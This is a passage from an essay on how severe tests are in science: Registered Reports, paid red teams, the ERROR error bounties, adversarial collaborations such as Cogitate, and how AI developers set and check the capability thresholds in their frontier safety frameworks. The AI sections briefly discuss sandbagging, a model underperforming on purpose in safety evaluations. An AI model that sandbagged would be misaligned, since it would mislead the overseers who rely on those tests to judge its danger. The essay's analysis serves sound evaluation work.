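But review did not seem to make the hypotheses clearer. On average, O'Mahony could clearly identify 69% of the hypotheses in a Registered Report and 68% of those in an ordinary paper. That is disappointing, because an author with a vague hypothesis has more room to declare success. O'Mahony suggests that the comparison may be unfair to Registered Reports, since authors who write a hypothesis to fit their results can easily make it sound precise. Even so, O'Mahony could not clearly identify about a third of the hypotheses in papers that had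 been through two rounds of review.

All these studies compare authors who chose a Registered Report with authors who didn't, and the first group may be more careful. Nosek (2022), in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*, proposed a randomised trial, which could separate the effect of the format from the kind of researcher who uses it. O'Mahony's coders also knew which kind of paper they were reading, and reviewers can rate a paper highly even if its result is wrong. Replicating the findings of both kinds of paper would provide the most useful evidence, but none of these studies did that.

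### Paying critics to find faults

Journal reviewers usually work unpaid and have little time to check data or code. In 2020 the psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that researchers should recruit a red team, a group of critics whose job is to find faults in a study. Ideally, the critics would join at the start and criticize each step as the researchers planned it.

Lakens and Leo Tiokhin tried the idea that year with Nicholas Coles, a psychologist who offered a study for criticism. Following a study from the start would have taken too long, so Coles and three co-authors supplied a manuscript they were about to send to a journal. Lakens and Tiokhin (2020), in *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)*, report that 22 people volunteered after a public appeal. The organisers randomly selected five to cover different areas of expertise, including statistics, study design and the psychology of emotion.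 Each critic received $200 and had three weeks with the manuscript, data, materials and code.

The critics sent in 107 reports. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist acting as neutral arbiter, decided that these contained 18 separate issues worth a reward, five of them major. The organisers gave $100 to charity for each major issue and $10 or $20 for each smaller one. The donations came to $660, which brought the total cost to $1,660, or about $330 per major issue, not counting the organisers' and Arslan's time.

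Two of the major issues were previously unknown limitations of a key manipulation, which is something researchers change to see its effect. Another concerned the calculation of how many participants the study needed. The other two were a wrongly reported statistical test in the supplementary material and missing information about the sample.

Coles and colleagues could have fixed the last two problems by editing the text. But editing and reanalysis can't show how people would have responded to a better manipulation. The researchers delayed submitting the paper and began a new study to address some of the problems. If the same critics had seen the plan before data collection, they could have saved the researchers much of that work, and Lakens and Tiokhin think the original study would have been substantially better.

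Another advantage of reviewing a test before it is run is that critics and authors must judge the design without knowing the results. Once the results are known, a critic may look harder for faults in a study whose conclusion they dislike, and an author may dismiss a fair objection because accepting it would mean giving up a success.

The organisers paid the critics a fixed fee because making them co-authors would have given them a reason to go easy on the paper. As co-authors, they would have lost a publication if their criticism made it unpublishable. The organisers also didn't want to pay only for faults, in case there were few to find. In interviews afterwards, critics said that the charity donations had not been much of an incentive and that they had enjoyed finding errors for decent pay.

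The only firm conclusion Lakens and Tiokhin draw from the trial is that a red team is feasible. The trial involved a single manuscript, and nobody sent it to ordinary reviewers to see how many of the five major issues they would have caught. But its authors had considered it ready to submit, so the trial gives at least one example of careful authors missing serious faults.

### Bounties for errors in published papers

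Arslan went on to help run ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), a larger programme that pays people to check papers after publication. It began at the University of Bern in February 2024 under the psychologist Malte Elson, and it copies the bug bounties that software companies pay to people who report security flaws. Its budget is 250,000 Swiss francs over four years, according to the University of Bern's *ERROR*.

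Elson thinks science relies too much on luck to find mistakes. Nature's *Cash for catching scientific errors* (2024) describes Elson's example, a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that European governments used to support cuts in public spending. Three years later, a doctoral student tried to reproduce the results for a class and found that a key calculation had left out five of the 20 countries it should have included. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the errors but stood by their overall conclusion.

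ERROR pays a reviewer up to 1,000 francs to check an influential paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of any errors, up to 2,500 francs. The paper's authors get 250 francs for cooperating and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none. ERROR chooses the papers and reviewers, and decides how serious each error is.

The first review, published in May 2024, covered a paper by the neuroscientist Jan Wessel on how to measure people's ability to stop themselves from acting. Part of the paper surveyed the methods of earlier studies. Russell Poldrack, another neuroscientist, checked 10% of those studies and found some wrongly copied values and other small errors, none of which changed the results. When Wessel had trainees check the rest, they found more mistakes and introduced new ones, as The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reported. Wessel later used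 a simulation to estimate a 96% chance that at least one error remained.

In January 2025, ERROR (2025) announced that a review by the political scientist Will Lowe had found a major error affecting a core conclusion of a 2018 paper that linked lethal force by American police to racial bias in the surrounding region. ERROR recommended that the authors seek a correction, and they responded graciously.

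Elson wrote in *The ERROR project* (2025) that the programme had published four reviews, including that one, by July 2025. It had planned about 100 over four years, or about one every two weeks. One major error in four papers is weak evidence of how common such errors are, since the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 81%.

The four papers are not a random sample of influential work either, because ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree. By August 2024, it had selected 134 papers, but only 17 authors had agreed. Some of the others no longer had their data or could not legally share it, but most didn't reply. Authors who suspect mistakes in their work have a reason to stay silent, so the programme may well find fewer serious errors than a random check would.

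Suitable reviewers are also hard to find. They may need more technical knowledge than the authors, and many people who have it are students or junior researchers who could damage their careers by criticising a senior colleague.

ERROR's checks don't address the problem that a self-written test creates. Poldrack said he had checked only whether Wessel's work was correct and had not looked for weaknesses in its design or interpretation. Such a check can show that an author really did get the reported result, but it would find nothing wrong with the drug trial that had a 15-point margin, as long as the company had copied the numbers correctly and run the right code. To find out whether a false claim would have failed the test, someone has to criticise the test itself, preferably while the author can still change it.

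### What reviewers can miss

In the previous section's example, the study's leading wording would let a false claim pass about 85% of the time. If reviewers notice the wording and make the author change it, a false claim will pass only 5% of the time. The change might also lower a true claim's chance of passing from almost 100% to 85%.

If reviewers always catch a test that is too easy, the likelihood ratio of a pass is 17. If they catch it half the time and a reader can't tell whether they did, a false claim has a 45% chance of passing and the ratio falls to about 2. Outside review therefore loses most of its value if reviewers are only moderately good at spotting easy tests.

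More reviewers help only if they notice different things. If three reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of spotting the wording, all three will miss it one time in eight, which raises the likelihood ratio to about 6. If they learned the same methods and share blind spots, they may all notice it or all miss it, and the ratio stays at 2. This is a real possibility in a small field where most experts have used similar questionnaires for years.

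Authors also influence who their critics are. The editor normally picks the reviewers of a Registered Report, but the author picks the journal. In the Red Team Challenge, Coles was both an author of the manuscript and one of the people behind the project. Coles asked Arslan to be the arbiter partly because Arslan had been sceptical of Coles's research plans at a conference, as Arslan explained in *Get your research project reviewed by The Red Team* (2020). That choice went against Coles's own interest, and an author who wanted an easier review could have chosen a friend. Personal ties also played a part in ERROR's first review. Wessel had gone to college with Elson, and they discussed which of Wessel's papers to submit. Wessel chose one with no co-authors so that nobody else would be blamed for a mistake.

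Review before a study also takes time. Researchers who submit a Registered Report can't start collecting data until the plan is accepted, which is a serious obstacle for a student with a deadline or a researcher studying an event they can't postpone. Peer Community In Registered Reports tries to shorten the delay by letting authors book a review in advance. Reviewers set time aside before the plan arrives, and the platform aims to evaluate it within days instead of weeks.

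A faster review still depends on whether anyone involved wants to find the flaw. Reviewers who think the claim is probably true may find a leading question sensible, as its author did. A critic who expects the claim to be false has more reason to ask whether it would pass the test even if it were false.

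## Adversarial collaboration: opponents agree on the test

In an adversarial collaboration, a critic who expects the claim to be false helps write the test. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman named the method and drew up rules for it, and Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) published a revised version in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* They presented the method as new, but had to print an *Erratum* (2001) a few months later. Edwin Locke had told them that Gary Latham and Miriam Erez, opponents in a dispute about goal setting, had already done much the same with Locke's help.

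Under the rules, a researcher who wants to rebut a colleague's paper first proposes a joint study. The two sides can ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter, who collects the data and settles disagreements. They design the study together and look for results that would change their minds, at least a little. Each side also says in advance how it would interpret a result that went against it, and the arbiter records this so that nobody can misremember it. Because the first study will probably not settle the matter, each side can then propose one more experiment. Everyone signs the same article, with separate discussions of a fixed length if they still disagree. The arbiter keeps the data and can publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate.

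Adversarial collaboration gives the opponent a say in the wording of the claim, the measure and the threshold for passing, and the arbiter's record shows when these were fixed. Writing down the interpretations of possible results in advance is meant to stop either side from explaining away a failure.

### What an opponent's prediction is worth

Kahneman and Amos Tversky had told people about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Most people thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller *and* active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. This mistake is called the conjunction effect. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people make it because they judge by how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group.

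They later found the same mistake when they asked how many women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Ralph Hertwig objected that this phrase can mean the two groups added together, just as "friends and colleagues" can. Anyone who read it that way would be right to give a higher number. Hertwig suggested two clearer phrases and expected the effect to disappear with both. Kahneman agreed about "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", but expected the effect to survive with "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement".

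Some invented probabilities show why the second phrase made a better test. Suppose that if Hertwig is right, the effect has a 90% chance of disappearing with either phrase. If Kahneman is right, it has an 85% chance of disappearing with "who are" but only a 15% chance with "and are". Suppose also that an observer starts out thinking the two are equally likely to be right.

| Result | Likelihood ratio for Hertwig | Observer's confidence in Hertwig |
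|---|---|---|
| Effect disappears with "who are" | 0.90 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.06 | 51% |
| Effect disappears with "and are" | 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6 | 86% |
| Effect survives with "and are" | 0.10 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.12 | 11% |

Hertwig would have been correct about "who are" and gained almost no support for his own theory, because Kahneman's theory made the same prediction. An author who believes a claim may not have thought much about how easily it could pass the test if it were false, but an opponent has, and will object if the test is too easy. An AI developer who says that a model lacks a dangerous ability could likewise ask someone who disagrees what score they would expect. In *Severity and Adversarial Collaborations*, Mayo was pleased that advocates of the method had begun to describe its tests in terms of severity.

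### Three experiments and no agreement

Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter and collected the data. In the first experiment, students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average was 25 for "bank tellers" and 40 for the "and are" version, which was the effect Kahneman had predicted. The "who are" version also produced the effect, with an average of 35, although both sides had expected it not to. But when the students judged a second character, James, no wording produced the effect.

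The researchers suspected that an extra item in the questionnaire, such as "high school teachers", had influenced the answers. Hertwig proposed a second experiment without it, and the effect disappeared with both of Hertwig's phrases but not with plain "and". Kahneman then proposed a third experiment with five extra items, which the students had to rank first, and the effect came back with "and are".

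Each follow-up therefore favoured the person who had proposed it. Both experiments were reasonable and both sides had agreed to the rules, but the choice of design still decided the result. Someone who read about only one experiment would have formed a much simpler and less accurate view.

Kahneman thought the first and third experiments had conclusively ruled out Hertwig's explanation. Hertwig thought it accounted well for the second and might still play a subtler part in the others. Hertwig did concede that ambiguous wording was only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman, who had been completely surprised by the second experiment, conceded that people sometimes override their first impression. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues later repeated the study in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* and reached a conclusion closer to Kahneman's.

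### The Cogitate test of two theories of consciousness

The largest trial of this method so far comes from research on consciousness, where self-written tests had become a recognised problem. Mudrik (2025) cites a finding that an experiment's methods alone can predict which theory it will support. In 2018 the neuroscientist Lucia Melloni and others, who called their group the Cogitate Consortium, began planning a joint test of two leading theories.

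Global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues developed, holds that people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. When new information enters this "workspace", the theory predicts a sudden burst of activity called ignition. Integrated information theory, from Giulio Tononi and colleagues, identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself, which it measures with a quantity called phi. Its proponents think the network with the most phi is probably towards the back of the brain.

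*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) set out the plan. Its co-authors included Dehaene, Tononi and Tononi's ally Christof Koch. The two camps and the neutral researchers had agreed on the predictions, on what would count as passing or failing, and on how to interpret the results. Only the neutral researchers then collected and analysed the data.

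*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reported the results from 256 participants. Of these, 120 had fMRI scans, which track blood flow, and 102 had magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. MEG and electrodes can follow rapid changes that fMRI misses, while fMRI covers the whole brain in more spatial detail than MEG.

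The participants saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like symbols, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They had to spot two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. In that case the letters and symbols didn't matter to the task, so the researchers could see how the brain responded to things that people saw clearly but didn't have to act on. The researchers used about a third of the fMRI and MEG data to refine their methods, then tested the predictions on the rest.

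| Question | Integrated information theory | Result | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | At the back, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | Held | Prefrontal cortex takes part | Held for the kind of picture, but mostly not for its orientation |
| What happens while the picture stays on screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | Held for the kind of picture, but not for its orientation | A burst in the prefrontal cortex when the picture appears and another when it goes | First burst found, second missing |
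| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts | Failed | Prefrontal cortex and specialised visual areas, briefly | Failed on the agreed measure, but found with an exploratory one |

To answer the first question, the researchers trained a computer program to use brain activity to identify what a person was looking at. It could tell faces from objects with more than 95% accuracy using electrode data from the back of the brain, and with about 70% accuracy using data from the prefrontal cortex. Guessing would have given 50%. But with prefrontal electrode or fMRI data, the program couldn't reliably tell which way a face was turned. With MEG data it was 35% accurate, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and some of that signal may have leaked from areas further back in the brain.

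The missing second burst was the clearest failure for workspace theory. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. The same analysis found the pattern in ten electrodes in visual areas, so the method could detect it. The prefrontal cortex had also responded strongly when the same pictures appeared.

Integrated information theory's prediction about synchrony failed most clearly. The researchers found some synchrony between areas at the back of the brain, but it was brief and at lower frequencies than the theory predicted. This result is less secure because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas relevant to this prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

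Workspace theory also failed on the agreed measure of synchrony. Because that measure was sensitive to noise, Ferrante and colleagues then tried an exploratory one and found the connection the theory had predicted. They had a sensible reason to look again and no theory of their own to defend. But a second measure gives a prediction another chance to pass even if it is false, so this result is weaker evidence than a pass on the agreed measure would have been.

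### Lenient rules and missing verdicts

Ferrante and colleagues made some of the predictions easy to pass. For example, a theory passed the test of sustained activity if the predicted pattern appeared for just one feature of the pictures. Integrated information theory passed because activity at the back of the brain tracked faces and objects for as long as they were visible, although information about a face's orientation faded after half a second.

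A rule like this makes a pass less informative and a failure more so. Suppose a theory gets three independent chances and needs one success to pass. If a true theory would succeed 80% of the time on each and a false one 20%, the true theory passes 99% of the time and the false one 49%. A true theory is therefore only about twice as likely as a false one to pass, but a false theory is 64 times as likely as a true one to fail all three (0.8³ ÷ 0.2³). Ferrante and colleagues similarly said that failed predictions were more valuable than confirmed ones.

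The two sides had agreed on rules for each prediction and on which predictions mattered more, but they had no formula for combining the results into a verdict on a theory. Each camp was therefore free to decide how much its failures mattered. Ferrante and colleagues called for such a formula and invited readers to weigh the evidence for themselves.

### How the two camps took their failures

The proponents of integrated information theory said the results supported their main claim, that the back of the brain is enough for consciousness. They counted the decoding results as a success, although the plan had classed that prediction as non-critical for their theory. The plan had classed the prediction about synchrony as critical, and it failed. They blamed this largely on the small number of electrodes, and suggested they might also have predicted the wrong frequency. The shortage of electrodes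 is a good excuse. They may also be right about the frequency, but if they can change it after seeing the results, the test was less of a risk to the theory than it seemed.

A reply on behalf of workspace theory, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, argued that the study had confirmed several key predictions, including the first burst and the synchrony between frontal and visual areas, though the synchrony came from the exploratory measure. Its main complaint was that every picture was clearly visible, so the study could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. Ferrante and colleagues had chosen clear pictures so that nobody could blame a failure on a weak signal.

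Workspace theory's prediction about the second burst has since changed. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a follow-up in monkeys and mice. It describes ignition at the end of a stimulus as "not a direct prediction" of workspace theory, because ignition should occur then only if the subject notices the end. The theory can now pass without this second burst, and the plan records only a "weak theoretical commitment" to it. The new plan also has the brain actively maintaining the picture for as long as the subject is conscious of it, rather than storing it silently between the two bursts, as in the Cogitate plan.

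The change may be justified, since the Cogitate participants had no reason to care when a picture disappeared. But the proponents could have made that argument before the experiment, when they instead agreed that a missing burst would challenge the theory.

Weakening a theory's commitment to a prediction reduces the confidence lost after a failed test much more than it reduces the confidence gained after a passed one. Suppose an observer starts 50% confident in a theory, and the second burst would appear 10% of the time if the theory were false. The table shows how confident the observer should be after each result.

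| Chance of a second burst if the theory is true | Confidence if it appears | Confidence if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (firm commitment) | 90% | 10% |
| 50% (weak commitment) | 83% | 36% |

A proponent who hedges gives up seven percentage points if the prediction succeeds and saves 26 if it fails. That makes it important to record how strongly each side is committed to a prediction before the results are in, as Gibbons and colleagues have now done. If the new study also finds no second burst, workspace theory will lose little, but the recorded commitments will explain why.

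Dehaene seems as confident in the theory as before. In a June commentary, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) call the brain signatures of conscious access "well established" and list ignition first. Ignition here means the burst of brain activity when something enters awareness, which the Cogitate results don't contradict.

### Whether the predictions were central

Some critics thought the study had not really tested the theories. The New York Times (2025) reported that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, objected that the researchers had not specified carefully enough where in the brain they would test each prediction. Lau, who has a rival theory, then helped write an open letter about integrated information theory. The letter, which had 124 signatories, called the theory pseudoscience and said the experiment did not test its fundamental claims. In *What makes a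 theory of consciousness unscientific?*, published in *Nature Neuroscience*, some of the signatories (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) argued at greater length that nobody could test the theory's core claims even in principle. Tononi and colleagues replied that the open letter "had much fervor and little fact".

Each theory has a mathematical or computational core and a proposal about where and how the brain carries it out. Ferrante and colleagues tested only the proposals, as they largely conceded, and warned that proponents could respond to a bad result by changing the proposal and keeping the core. For integrated information theory, they had little alternative to testing the proposal because, as critics point out, nobody can currently calculate phi for a human brain.

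Neither side has much reason to test its theory's core claims, since a theorist would rather risk a claim that can fail without refuting the rest of the theory. The opponent should object, but also has a theory to protect, so both may settle for a test that can't seriously damage either theory. The arbiter can push for a more demanding test but can't force anyone to take part.

The psychologist Joel Snyder, who signed the critics' commentary, also objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions, so the experiment was not a precise test of either of the two theories it compared. In their *Nature* paper, Ferrante and colleagues list several theories that share some of the predictions. For example, recurrent processing theory also expects the back of the brain to hold information about what a person sees.

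Opponents check a test only against their own alternative. Suppose theory A gives a result a 90% chance and theory B gives it 10%. If one of them must be right and they start out equally likely, the result raises A's probability from 50% to 90%. If a theory C also gives the result a 90% chance, and all three start out equally likely, the result raises A only from 33% to 47%, and C by the same amount. The result counts against B in both cases, but it supports A much less in the second. A survey mentioned in the New York Times article found 29 theories of consciousness, so a test that separates two of them may leave a lot undecided.

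*Beyond Cortical Signatures* goes further and says the more important lesson of Cogitate is about the measurements, not the theories. That seems too generous to the theories. Their proponents knew what the measurements could do, helped choose the predictions, and then treated the failed predictions as less important than the ones that held.

### How often anyone changes their mind

Years later, Kahneman gave a lecture on the method, and the published version, *Adversarial Collaboration*, opened with the line "People don't change their minds". The best evidence on this comes from Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They searched the literature for adversarial collaborations and contacted 87 people from 18 projects. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects replied, including three arbiters.

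About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent more than themselves, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough. Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

This could mean that people are stubborn even under the best conditions, or that most of the results were too mixed to justify abandoning a position. One arbiter of several projects favoured the second explanation and said that both sides had usually exaggerated beforehand. The answers can't show which explanation is right, because Isch and colleagues asked people to remember how their views had changed instead of measuring them before and after.

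The survey also misses failed collaborations. All 29 respondents came from projects that the participants had published or nearly finished. Isch and colleagues found one project in which the two sides had given up on a joint paper and published separately, but nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Other collaborations may have collapsed without a trace, so nobody knows how often opponents who start one finish it. Clark and Tetlock have also campaigned for the method, which gives them a stake in its reputation.

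Most of the people who did finish thought the work was better than their other research, and none thought it was worse. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, although nine of those had reservations. Several had become more sceptical of behavioural science in general, after watching capable colleagues make different choices about the same question and seeing how much depended on those choices. One had become more convinced that many experiments are designed in ways that help to support an argument.

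Changing the proponents' minds may be the wrong goal. Oscar Ferrante said on a podcast from The Transmitter (2025) that one project was never going to be enough for that, and he hoped students would take up the questions it had raised. The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the best one can hope for is that *other* people change their minds. Neither side has to concede for that to happen, but those people need to know what each side predicted and how firmly. The Cogitate plan gave them most of that information. Without it, they would have had a hard time telling that workspace theory's prediction about the second burst had changed.

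A single study may also be too short for views to shift. *How Do Scientific Views Change?* describes a longer programme in which three laboratories with different theories of working memory kept testing each other's predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried adversarial collaboration on disagreements about AI risk, where the two sides can't run an experiment to settle the main question.

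The method can't help when one side refuses to take part, and those with the most to lose have the most reason to refuse. Isch and colleagues suspect that researchers who doubt their own theories are especially likely to stay away. They suggest recruiting less prominent supporters of a theory when its main proponents won't join. This would allow the test to go ahead, but the main proponents could dismiss a failure by saying they had never agreed to the prediction.

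## How AI developers set and revise their own safety thresholds

AI developers mostly decide for themselves, without an opponent's agreement, what would count as a dangerous model. They publish their rules in frontier safety frameworks. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025. METR found that nine of the twelve specified which capabilities would call for stronger protections, and eight said when they would stop developing a model.

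### From a fear to a decision

Under a safety framework, a developer identifies a threat, sets a capability threshold, chooses a proxy test, scores the model on it and makes a decision. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers all five steps for cyberattacks.

The threat is that someone could use a model to hack military or industrial systems, or that a model could break into OpenAI's own. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be new, meaning nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible. Finally, OpenAI must be able to measure the ability that would cause it. If nobody can measure a danger yet, OpenAI researches it further but sets no threshold. One example is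 sandbagging, when a model does worse in a safety test than it would in real use.

OpenAI then sets two thresholds. It rates a model High if the model removes the bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

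OpenAI can't test a model's capabilities on real power stations, so it uses automated proxy tests and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the scores alongside other evidence, such as how reliable the tests are, and can ask for more research before it recommends a decision.

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it, according to the passages METR quotes from version 3.0 of the company's framework. A model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources adds to the expected harm "at severe scale". Applying this threshold requires estimating the added harm, and for Gemini 3 Pro the company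 relied partly on its own staff's judgement.

Anthropic decides less in advance. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues from all the evidence.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the model | Its own specialists, usually with some outside feedback | Its own staff, with outside testers if OpenAI thinks the model warrants them |
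| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff | The chief executive or a delegate, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice |
| Who can step in | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report if the decision leans heavily on comparisons with rivals | The board can reverse the decision |
| Who amends the framework | The same two officers propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust | The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides |

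The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, comes closer to being an outside body than any other group in the table. OpenAI's leaders appoint every member of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without its advice.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. But Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. If it decides that a model has not, it doesn't have to get an outside review unless its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

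### When the claimant wants to find nothing

Careless work tends to hide effects, which is a problem for most scientists because they hope to find one. But it helps a developer running a rule-out evaluation, who hopes to find nothing, as in a non-inferiority trial. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains that if evaluators in such a test can't get the model to do well on the proxy tasks, they conclude that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to release.

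How much the failures show depends first on how many there are. Suppose a model fails every one of *n* independent attempts at a task. The highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that solves:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

| Attempts, all failed | True success rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
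| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a developer reports ten failures in ten attempts, the true success rate could still be 26%. At that rate, a user who made ten attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the rate could still be 3%, and a determined group making 1,000 attempts would then expect about 30 successes.

Whether 3% is too high depends on the threat. A hacker may need to succeed only once and can often tell immediately whether an attack has worked. Someone building a weapon may have to get many steps right in a row, with no easy way to check each one. A model that got each of five steps right 26% of the time would get through all five about once in 850 attempts.

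The table also assumes the attempts are independent. If a fault in the test software stops the model from using a tool it needs, all 100 attempts will fail for the same reason and provide little more evidence than one would.

A success is much easier to interpret than a failure, because one genuine success refutes the claim that a model can't do something, while no number of failures proves it.

### Getting the model to show what it can do

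Running more trials doesn't help if the tester's set-up brings out too little of what the model can do. Suppose a skilled attacker with good tools could make a model succeed 30% of the time, but the developer's simpler set-up gets only 5%. Suppose also that the developer passes the model only if it fails all ten attempts. The model would do that less than 3% of the time with the attacker's set-up but 60% of the time with the developer's, so the severity of the test drops from 97% to 40%.

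OpenAI's framework has sensible rules against underestimating what a model can do. Testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its highest settings and with the best tools available. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model could do in real use, because people keep finding better ways to use the same model. That is realistic, but it means a low score can't show that the model lacks an ability unless the developer also has some idea how much higher the true figure might be.

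In a review of its first year under the policy, posted in October 2024 on its page of policy updates (2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques. These included chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before answering, and best-of-N, in which it produces several answers and the tester keeps the best. If a model gets a task right 5% of the time and testers can recognise a correct answer, allowing ten tries raises the success rate to 40%. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and said it had begun to track such gaps.

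An outsider can measure an elicitation gap directly only by running the developer's own tasks on the same model and checking whether the model scores higher. Scores on different tasks can't show this. For example, OpenAI reported that its model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. The security firm Irregular, in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reported a 39% success rate on the "Hard" problems in its own test, FrontierCyber. Irregular's problems involve finding new flaws in real software and hardware, so comparing the two scores doesn't show which tester got more out of the model.

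Scores at several budgets would be more useful, because readers could see whether performance was still rising when testing stopped. The outside reviewers of Mythos 5.1 requested such scores.

### Ten assumptions behind a pass

Barnett and Thiergart, writing at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, list what must be true before a model's failure on a proxy task shows that the model is safe. They name three assumptions about an existing model and seven more about forecasting its successors, and don't regard the list as complete. Forecasts matter because developers hope to spot "precursor" abilities, which should appear before the dangerous ones, while there is still time to stop.

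| Assumption | What happens if it is wrong |
|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Testers have thought of every relevant threat | The model causes harm by a route nobody tested |
| A model that fails the proxy task can't do the dangerous one | The model finds another way to do the dangerous task |
| Testers have brought out the model's full ability | Someone with better methods gets more from it, or the model has underperformed on purpose |
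| **Future models** | |
| Testers have thought of the threats the next models will pose | A new ability opens a route that nobody foresaw |
| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | The warning sign is there, but the test misses it |
| The dangerous ability can't develop without the precursors | The danger arrives with no warning sign |
| Testers have fully brought out the precursor abilities | The warning sign comes too late |
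| Precursors appear well before the danger, as computing power grows | One training run takes a model past both |
| Developers track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms | Models improve faster than their computing power suggests |
| Forecasts from all this are accurate | Developers expect a safe model and get a dangerous one |

They think developers might be able to justify the first three assumptions when the worry is human misuse. Testers can consult weapons experts and security specialists, and can have fuller access to the model than the public does. When the worry is a model acting on its own, they currently see no way to justify assuming that the proxy tasks are reliable or that testers have brought out the model's full ability. Such a model might notice routes that people don't, or succeed by a method that needs none of the skills tested. Of the assumptions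 about future models, they are most hopeful about tracking what improves those models, if developers report it honestly.

They want a proxy task to be *necessary*, meaning that no model could do the dangerous task without being able to do the proxy. This is stricter than it needs to be for a pass to count as evidence, which only requires that most dangerous models would succeed at the proxy. In the first section's example, 10% of dangerous models passed the test, and a pass still had a likelihood ratio of 9.5.

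Small gaps in testing add up. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing because testers overlooked the threat, another 10% because the proxy was poor, and another 10% because they elicited too little of the model's capability. If these chances are independent, the model passes 27% of the time, and the likelihood ratio falls from 9.5 to about 3.5. That may be enough for an ordinary product, but Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with catastrophes. They want regulators to halt development if a developer can't show that the assumptions very probably hold.

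### Moving the line

Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last five months of that period. A public changelog has an entry for each version, usually with reasons for the changes, so outsiders can follow them more easily than psychologists can follow undisclosed departures from a preregistered plan.

The October 2024 revision removed the requirement to use tests specified in advance. Anthropic said that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. From then on, the company had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold.

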